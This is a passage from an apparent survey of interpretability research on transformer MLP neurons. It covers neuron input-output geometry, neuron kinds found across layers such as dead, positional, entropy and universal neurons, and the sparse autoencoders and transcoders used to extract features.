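The angle between a neuron's key and value is also informative. A neuron without a gate measures the component of the residual stream along w_in, then adds a × w_out to the stream, which changes that component by a × (w_in · w_out). If the cosine between the two vectors is positive, an active neuron strengthens the direction it detected. If the cosine is negative, the neuron weakens that direction, as in the example of a neuron that caps the evidence for Python code. If the cosine is zero, the neuron writes something new and leaves its input direction unchanged.

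In a gated neuron, the activation itself contains the factor w_in · r, so the change is proportional to what is already there. Leaving out normalisation,

new component along w_in = old component × (1 + Act(w_gate · r) × (w_in · w_out))

When the gate value is 1, the component grows by 60% if w_in · w_out is 0.6 and shrinks by 60% if it is −0.6, whether the component was positive or negative.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) computed these cosines for every MLP neuron in 12 open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. In all 12, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. They also sorted the neurons into six classes, counting two vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The counts for OLMo-7B, an open model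 from the Allen Institute for AI, are as follows.

| Class | What the output vector is aligned with | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | the input vector (same direction) and the gate vector | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | the input vector (same direction) only | 122,347 |
| Depletion | the input vector (opposite direction) and the gate vector | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | the input vector (opposite direction) only | 12,483 |
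| Proportional change | the gate vector only | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | neither | 192,377 |

About 35% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, which strengthen one direction when the gate detects another. In all the models, this class is most common in the early-middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write along one of the directions they read, compared with a quarter in the model as a whole.

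"Strengthening" is a loose term, because the cosines are almost never close to 1. A neuron that detects "Ireland" might write "Dublin", a related direction that also adds new information. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early neurons of this kind add facts related to what the text mentions, while late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested either suggestion by ablation.

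The sign of the cosine can also be misread, because a neuron with a negative cosine can promote a token. One conditional depletion neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B has the token "these" as its output. It is most active where "today" or "nowadays" would be a plausible continuation and the stream points away from "these". By shrinking that negative component, the neuron makes "these" more likely, which makes sense because "these days" would also fit there.

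The neuron's gate and input vectors both check for roughly the same condition, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Two vectors can be orthogonal and still both resemble a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that responds only when the input has a positive component along both vectors covers a smaller region of the space than one that checks either alone, so it can detect a concept more precisely.

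The change from strengthening to removing may be specific to gated models. An earlier analysis of GPT-2, which has no gates, found neurons with strongly negative cosines mostly in the early layers. A study of OPT, a Meta model with ReLU neurons, also found early neurons that detect a token and suppress it.

### Splitting one neuron into several channels

A single list of tokens describes a polysemantic neuron poorly because the neuron's output vector mixes several themes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method meant to separate these themes using only the weights. It relies on kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is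 about 1,000. High kurtosis therefore means that a vector affects a few tokens strongly and most hardly at all.

To check whether high kurtosis goes with having a single meaning, the researchers used neurons that others had identified as encoding a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, the median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers, and in OLMo-7B it had higher kurtosis than 95%.

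ROTATE starts from one weight vector w and looks for a vector v of the same length that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It does this by minimising

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Without the cosine term, the search could end at any direction that affects few tokens, whether or not the neuron uses it. The method then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search has to find a different theme. After 50 rounds, the resulting directions, called vocabulary channels, can be combined to reconstruct w with a cosine above 0.95.

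Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed one channel from a neuron's output vector and had the model put the vector into words, that channel's tokens became 87 to 90% less frequent. Removing a different channel made those tokens somewhat more frequent on average, but the effect varied a lot.

On the input side, removing a channel from the gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on other texts. Removing a channel was bound to have a large effect on its own texts, because the researchers had assigned each text to the channel that best matched its residual stream.

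A language model then combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, another language model judged whether these descriptions explained an activation better than ones based on top examples. ROTATE won 63 to 69% of comparisons with the strongest activation-based method on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. On the top 100 texts, it did about as well as a simpler method that combines top examples and projected tokens. This is the expected result if top examples show a neuron's strongest response but miss its weaker ones.

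However, the comparison is only partly between weights and texts. The search for channels uses no data, but the language model that described each channel also received the texts on which that channel was most active. The researchers also chose most of the layers because they align well with the vocabulary, and ROTATE's advantage over other ways of splitting the weights was smaller in layer 4 of Gemma.

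### What the memory account leaves out

A layer's output typically combines contributions from many neurons, although the word "memory" suggests that an input matches one key and retrieves one stored item. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output differed from every individual neuron's top token. For example, if one neuron adds 3 to the logit of " cat" and 2 to " dog", and another adds 3 to " horse" and 2 to " dog", their sum favours " dog". When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

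A few strong neurons don't necessarily explain a layer's summed output in newer models either. In the Phi-2 example from *Contrastive Projection*, an MLP layer wrote a direction related to food at the word "dog". The top ten neurons supplied only about 10% of it, and hundreds of others supplied the rest. The summed output can also be harder to interpret than single neurons. In GPT-2, only 12% of the top tokens for a whole layer's output belonged to a theme other than common words or punctuation, compared with 37% for single neurons.

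The layer's output is only one contribution to the prediction. In the Wikipedia model, the top-ranked token before an MLP layer usually stayed the same after it, even though the layer's output ranked a different token first. When the top token did change, the new one was usually a compromise that neither the residual stream nor the layer's output had ranked first.

Some neurons have effects that don't appear in a list of the tokens they promote. Entropy neurons write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Their output changes the length of the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation rescales all the logits together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the odds between them are about 7.4 to 1. Halving both logits reduces the odds to about 2.7 to 1 without changing which token leads. Other neurons effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend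 to the start of the text, where there is little to copy.

Gerstner and Schütze found only two entropy neurons and four of these attention neurons in OLMo-7B. But by similarly strict criteria, only 2,729 of the model's 352,256 neurons clearly affected particular sets of tokens, and most of those were in the final layers. The cut-offs are partly arbitrary, and a neuron that doesn't meet them may still promote tokens more diffusely. Its output may also act mainly through later layers, which a projection onto the vocabulary cannot show.

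## Kinds of neuron found from the first layer to the last

Most neurons have no simple description. Researchers have sorted those that do by what activates them and, near the output, by how they change the prediction. Many of the resulting kinds occur mainly at a particular depth.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

The first layers resisted this work longest. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, reported almost no progress on early MLP neurons in ordinary transformers, despite much effort. They therefore changed the transformer, replacing GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

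SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, so each neuron's activation depends on the other neurons' inputs. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. In the first, the softmax gives the leading neuron a weight of about 0.95, and its activation is 3.8. In the second, every neuron gets a weight of 1/4 and an activation of 0.5, so the length of the vector falls to 1. A feature that lies along one neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, while a feature spread over several loses most of it. This encourages the model to put features on single neurons during training.

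Using SoLU alone hurt performance as much as shrinking the model by 30 to 50%. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. With this step, SoLU models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters predicted text about as well as ordinary ones.

Three of the researchers then rated 600 neurons without knowing which model each came from. The sample had 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. The raters spent one or two minutes on each neuron's top examples and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about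 five neurons that could easily be due to chance. The normalisation step may account for part of the gain, because a 16-layer model with that step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure. Further experiments suggested that a neuron's strong activations do not reliably show what its weaker activations mean, even when the strong ones have a single meaning, and especially when the model was designed to make them so.

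The researchers had also warned from the start that SoLU may hide features. If SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, the normalisation step can enlarge it again for the rest of the model, and anyone who inspects the activations before that step will miss it. As a check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations fell on unrelated text much more often than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits a model that keeps further features in superposition.

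### From tokens to words and back

In the SoLU models, early neurons often merge tokens into meaningful units, which Elhage and colleagues call detokenization. For example, one neuron activates on "ing" when it follows "Trend", marking the word "Trending". Other early neurons distinguish uses of the same token. One responds to "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of the three responds to it in English. Separate neurons also respond to the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in HTML.

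Middle neurons often respond to more abstract properties. One is active on a number only when it counts people, whether the number is written in digits or in words. Late neurons often do the reverse of the early ones and turn words back into tokens. One neuron in the last layer is active on "st" and raises the logit of "rag", which continues the word "stragglers". Another is active on "n" and raises the logit of "app", as in "nappies". Such neurons work like extra vocabulary entries for words that the model can only output one token at a time.

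The researchers found these neurons through open-ended exploration, not a systematic count, and they call the overall layout across layers very preliminary. Their evidence is strongest for a one-layer model, where an MLP neuron affects only the logits. One neuron in that model activates on base64, which encodes binary data as letters and digits. Its output vector raises the logits of tokens made of random mixed-case letters and lowers those of common English words, as expected of a base64 detector.

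The shift from wording to topics agrees with Geva and colleagues' annotations of their Wikipedia model. The token-spelling neurons complicate the idea that abstraction rises steadily, since the last layers partly return to individual tokens.

### Dead neurons and neurons that erase a token

Ordinary transformers also contain early neurons with simple triggers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so inactive neurons output exactly zero and active ones are easy to count.

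Many neurons were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. A dead neuron might still respond to a pattern too rare to occur in the sample. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have more neurons than they need because they mostly detect words and short phrases, which are few compared with the fine distinctions of meaning in later layers.

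Some of the active neurons in the early layers are token detectors. A neuron counted as one if it responded to at most five tokens, was active at least 95% of the time when one of them was present, and had at least 95% of its activations on those tokens. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, or about 0.2% of its 2.4 million. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather", " weather" and " Weather".

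The output vector of this weather neuron raises the logits of " patterns" and " conditions", which are likely next words, and lowers those of " weather" and its variants. Over 80% of the token detectors similarly lower the logits of the tokens that activate them. The residual stream starts out representing the current token and must end up representing a prediction of the next one, so it makes sense to remove the current token along the way. Voita and colleagues inferred this role from the output vectors and did not intervene on the neurons to confirm it.

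The detectors are also relevant to whether later features are built from earlier ones. In the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. The same is true of sequences of two and three tokens. Token detection therefore seems to be divided among the layers, and a detector in layer 10 need not use anything that the detectors in layer 5 computed.

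The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to many more tokens than those in the other models. It normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP layer, whereas the other models do so before. A small difference in design can evidently change which kinds of neuron a model has. Dead neurons are harder to define in models with smooth or gated activations, which are rarely exactly zero.

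### Neurons that track position

Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text and hardly at all to the token itself. Voita and colleagues identified them by the mutual information between position and activity. If f(p) is how often a neuron is active at position p, and f is its average over all T positions, then

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ f(p) log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f)) ]

A neuron scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it is active at every position in the first half of a text and at none in the second half, and 0 if it is active half the time at every position. Voita and colleagues counted any neuron that scored above 0.05 as positional. They measured the scores on Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code.

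In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten positional neurons oscillate, turning on and off at intervals as the position increases. Their patterns are similar but shifted along the text, and together they cover every position. The larger models have no oscillating neurons. Their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as being inactive beyond a certain position. A small model trained without positional vectors in its input also developed positional neurons, but none oscillated.

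Positional neurons don't fit the key-value account well, because their input vectors match no pattern in the wording and their output vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A neuron found in one model could be an accident of that model's training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore compared five GPT-2 models that started training from different random weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron with the most similar activations over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline to obtain the neuron's excess correlation:

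excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a single neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and the best random mixture has a correlation of 0.2, the difference is 0.6. This baseline shows whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions in the same layer.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%, and they could not establish why it was higher there. The threshold is arbitrary, and a low count doesn't mean that the models learned different features, since two models could spread the same feature over different combinations of neurons.

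Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons with a single meaning. To classify them, the researchers ran several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a yes-or-no label explains. A label such as "this token contains a digit" scores 1 if the neuron always has one activation on tokens with digits and another on all other tokens, and 0 if the label explains none of the variation.

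The most common universal neurons are unigram neurons, which respond to a single word or fragment and occur mainly in the first two layers. Many have near-duplicates that differ, for instance, in whether they respond when the fragment is in the middle of a word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend the embedding by adding information about a token that its starting vector does not contain. Eighteen of the 26 letters also have a universal neuron that responds most to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it.

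Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma. They occur most often in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0. Positional neurons appear in layers 0 to 2, much as in OPT. Neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms occur throughout the network. A large group responds to topics or places, with separate neurons for Canada, Japan and Latin America. Automated labels capture these topics poorly, so the classification probably misses many of these neurons.

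In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), Nandan, Chou and colleagues followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. With a similar threshold, the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, and the effect was largest in the first layer.

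As a comparison, Nandan and colleagues removed all the non-universal neurons in GPT-2 Small, about 94% of the total, and report that the predictions changed very little. This result needs an independent check. If it is right, the model could do without nearly all of its MLP neurons, which would be surprising because many neurons usually contribute to a layer's output.

### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

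Sparse probing, which restricts an ordinary probe to a few neurons, is another way to find neurons for a topic or context. To study the compound "social security", for instance, a researcher could label the places where "security" follows "social" and the places where either word occurs without the other, and then measure how well the best single neuron separates them, then the best two, and so on. If one neuron is enough, it is a candidate detector for the compound, but if accuracy keeps rising as the probe gains neurons, the feature is probably spread over several.

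According to Gibson's *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), Gurnee and others used sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) to show that many language models have context-sensitive neurons, including neurons for French text. Sparse probing requires labels and many recorded activations, but Gibson found context-sensitive neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small using the model's weights and one piece of text.

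The method relies on six of the twelve attention heads in that layer. They spread their attention over a long stretch of earlier text, and the particular tokens affect it only weakly. A head's weight on a token is that token's score divided by the sum of the scores of all the tokens. For these heads, the sum is fairly stable from text to text, because it averages over many tokens. Gibson therefore measured it once, on a "calibration text", and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined contribution to the input of neuron j is then roughly a weighted sum over the preceding text:

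contribution to neuron j ≈ Σᵢ (weight of position i) × cⱼ(token at position i)

Here cⱼ gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed score for neuron j. Sorting the vocabulary by this score shows what kind of text raises or lowers the neuron's input. For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "UK", "favour" and "centre", and the lowest include "color", "center" and "Texas". The neuron is active on Commonwealth English and inactive on American English. In an invented example, the heads weight 200 tokens equally, and each British spelling scores 50, each American spelling −50 and every other token 0. If the 200 tokens include four British spellings and one American spelling, they add (4 − 1) × 50 / 200 = 0.75 to the neuron's input.

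Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so its description can't be an artefact of the examples, as the descriptions of some units were in Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study. Across the context-sensitive neurons, the median correlation between the approximate and true contributions was 0.95 on 1,000 web texts. The approximation is worse for texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. For example, it underestimated how strongly the Bible drives a neuron for religious text. The correlation also doesn't test whether the human label for a neuron is right.

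Gibson analysed only the first layer in detail, and the method does not extend easily to models with rotary position encoding, which Pythia and most current open models use. In those models, which of two tokens an attention head attends to more can depend on the tokens' positions.

Neuron 704, in the first layer, responds to the variety of English a passage is written in. This is a fairly abstract property for a neuron to detect without input from earlier MLP features.

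### Neurons that control attention and confidence

Some neurons are easier to describe by what they do than by what they detect. For example, some switch off an attention head by directing it to the marker at the start of the text, from which the head copies little. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector that the median head copies from this marker is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

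Gurnee and colleagues tested one such neuron in layer 4 by removing its contribution only from the input of a head in layer 5. When the neuron was active, this made the head attend less to the start marker and produce a larger output. This is direct evidence that an earlier neuron affects a later component, although the neuron regulates the head and does not supply it with a feature.

In the second half of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, become increasingly common. At the very end, neurons that lower the logits of such a set become much more common. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The suppressing neurons are more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain,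 and that they make the prediction less confident. If so, late MLP layers both promote and suppress concepts, whereas Geva and colleagues emphasised promotion.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether entropy neurons really act through the final normalisation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average in two ways. They either let the final normalisation respond to the change, which gave the total effect on the loss, or kept its scale fixed, which gave the direct effect. From these,

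share of the effect due to normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, the indirect share is 80%. In GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects were about equal for 100 random neurons, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total for six entropy neurons. These six neurons write in directions that make up only about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

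One of the six keeps the model from becoming too confident on repeated text. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model predicts each next token with high confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the original passage, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

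Induction heads help to activate this neuron, which is in layer 11. Forcing one such head in layer 5 to attend only to the start of the text reduced the neuron's activation. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level on the first pass.

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If the factor is 0.1, a token 100 times as common as another gains 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, relative to it, which multiplies the odds between them by about 1.6. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens. One neuron in Pythia 410M increases this tendency by lowering the logits of common tokens, apparently because the model on average predicts them more often than their frequency warrants.

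Most of this evidence comes from models that were small or already old when researchers studied them. The newest models in the table below are Gemma 2B and OLMo-7B, both from 2024. Between them, they provide evidence only for entropy neurons and neurons that switch off attention heads, and Gerstner and Schütze found just a handful in OLMo-7B.

| Kind of neuron | Typical depth | Models | Extent of the evidence |
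|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | First half | OPT, except the 350M model | One older family with ReLU, up to 66B parameters |
| Single-token | First half; first two layers in GPT-2 | OPT, GPT-2 | Older models, up to 66B |
| Positional | Mostly early | OPT, GPT-2 | Older models, up to 66B |
| Context-sensitive, found from weights | First layer | GPT-2 Small | One small older model |
| Token-merging | Early | SoLU models | One experimental family from 2022 |
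| Previous-token | Layers 4 to 6 | GPT-2 | Small older models |
| Switches off an attention head | Layer 4 of 24 in the example above | GPT-2 Medium, OLMo-7B | Also found in a 2024 model |
| Grammatical | No fixed depth | GPT-2 | Small older models |
| Abstract properties | Middle | SoLU models | One experimental family from 2022 |
| Promotes a set of tokens | Second half | GPT-2 Medium, Pythia | Older models, up to 6.9B |
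| Suppresses a set of tokens | Last layers | GPT-2 Medium, Pythia | Older models, up to 6.9B |
| Token-spelling | Late | SoLU models | One experimental family from 2022 |
| Token frequency | Last layer | GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M and 1B | Small older models |
| Entropy | Last layer | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, OLMo-7B | Several families, including 2024 models |

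## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Superposition can spread a feature over many neurons, so from 2023 onwards researchers increasingly studied learned directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. They find these directions by training a second, simpler network on the model's activations, and call the full set a dictionary.

An alternative to decomposing a model's activations is to train a language model whose neurons each have a single meaning. The SoLU models had made some progress towards this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) went further and trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a hypothetical case in which four equally likely contexts, A to D, each call for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron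 that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects "A or B", the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Giving the neuron two meanings therefore lowers the loss, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that it was better to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations afterwards.

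### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x and turns it into a longer list of feature activations f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder, decoder and loss are

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i, so x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector b_d. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each direction is fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing x̂ by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

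For example, take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, b_e is zero, and x − b_d is (2, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (2, 1) | Activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.99, −0.14) | −2.12 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1 × (0.8, −0.6), which gives (2, 1) again. Neither of the two active features corresponds to a single neuron.

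The penalty leads training to these directions. Suppose only feature 1 is present on another token, again with a strength of 2, so the vector is (1.2, 1.6). This dictionary uses one active feature to rebuild the vector, with a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary whose directions are the two neurons could rebuild it equally well, but both features would have to be active, and the penalty would be 2.8λ.

The penalty also tends to make an SAE of this kind underestimate how strongly features are present. With λ = 0.2, the perfect reconstruction of (2, 1) has a loss of 0.6. If the encoder lowers both activations by 0.1, the squared error rises to 0.02 but the penalty falls to 0.56, for a total of 0.58. Many later SAEs instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

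In practice the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 text. The features have similar decoder directions, but their encoder vectors point further apart, which helps the encoder distinguish the three kinds of text.

### Towards Monosemanticity

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. With only one layer, a feature's effect on the logits is nearly linear and easy to compute. They recorded the neurons' activations on 40 million passages and trained SAEs on 8 billion of the resulting vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features (1 to 256 times the number of neurons). During training, they repeatedly reset features that had stopped activating to fit inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

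Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never activated in 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million tokens and behaved oddly in other ways. The researchers left both groups out of the ratings that follow.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples covered the full range of activation strengths, because the top examples alone can be misleading. Each score, out of 14, reflected how specific the rater's description was and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the feature or neuron promoted. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and 162 features and neurons in total.

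Automated ratings gave the same result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit from some examples, then used only that description to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the same description to identify which tokens a unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

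One feature that was studied in detail responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the activation is above 5 but only 25% when it is barely above zero, so weak activations are much less specific to Arabic. The feature also misses some Arabic text, including several examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

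The feature raises the logits of tokens that make up Arabic characters, and removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE had no access to these effects during training, so they are good evidence that the model uses the feature and that it does not just reflect a pattern in the data. Examining single neurons would not have revealed the feature, because its direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from different random weights, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

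Bricken and colleagues picked this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. To test the whole dictionary, they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This damaged the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the MLP layer did, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. These percentages probably overstate the method's success, since the remainder may consist of a great many rare features. As a control, the researchers also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features were for single tokens, and the researchers could find no sensible description for others.

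### What an autoencoder leaves out

An SAE describes what is present in a layer's activations, but not how the layer computed it. The Arabic feature is a combination of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so explaining how it is computed means explaining all of them. In a comment published with the study, Nanda reported a similar pattern in an SAE trained on a different one-layer model, where 92% of features were spread over more than ten neurons and only 4% were well explained by a single neuron. In larger models, a feature may involve thousands of neurons.

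One can still measure how much a feature before the MLP layer affects a feature after it on a given text, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the result may not hold for any other text. For example, a slightly stronger signal for " ice" raises the "ice cream" neuron's activation when " cream" is present but has no effect when " cream" is absent. A feature after the layer depends on many such neurons. A feature for Polish surnames might activate it on one text, a feature for English surnames might activate it on another, and on a third the Polish surname feature might have no effect. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure but doesn't explain the effect on any particular text.

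### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer. It reads the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

A transcoder's formulas are nearly the same as an SAE's, but its target differs from its input. It is in effect another MLP layer, much wider than the original and with far fewer units active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that it adds to the output, just as a neuron has a key and a value.

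Since a transcoder's encoder reads the residual stream directly, researchers can compare a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Without using example texts, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the best-matching tokens for one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests that it detects Eastern European surnames. The connection between features in two layers is also a fixed dot product, which makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits.

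Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features, even though a transcoder learns to imitate a function rather than compress a vector. They examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which features came from which. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was larger for features that seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, which made up 16 of the interpretable SAE features but only 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

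They also replaced the MLP layer's output with each dictionary's approximation of it and measured the increase in the model's loss. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs with the same number of active features. But they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

### Adding a linear shortcut

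Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, repeated the comparison with TopK in place of the penalty. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁ x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The extra term addresses a mismatch between transcoders and MLP layers. As long as the same 32 features stay active, a transcoder's output can change only along their 32 decoder directions. A real MLP layer has many more active neurons, and its output can change in many more directions. The matrix W_skip can model the linear part of this behaviour, so the features only need to model the rest.

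To score a feature, Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of it and then decide, from the description alone, which of 100 passages activate it. Half of the passages do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each cell in the table gives this detection accuracy, followed by the increase in the model's loss when the dictionary replaces the MLP layer. A dash means they reported no result.

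| Model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2%, 1.10% | 78.7%, 1.23% | 80.9%, 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2%, 0.79% | 77.5%, 1.46% | 81.1%, 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7%, 0.49% | – | 83.8%, 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7%, 1.50% | – | 79.4%, 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8%, 1.60% | – | 79.6%, 0.53% |

Skip transcoders outperformed SAEs on both measures in every row. The descriptions of transcoder features were also more accurate for weak activations, where SAE features are often least clear.

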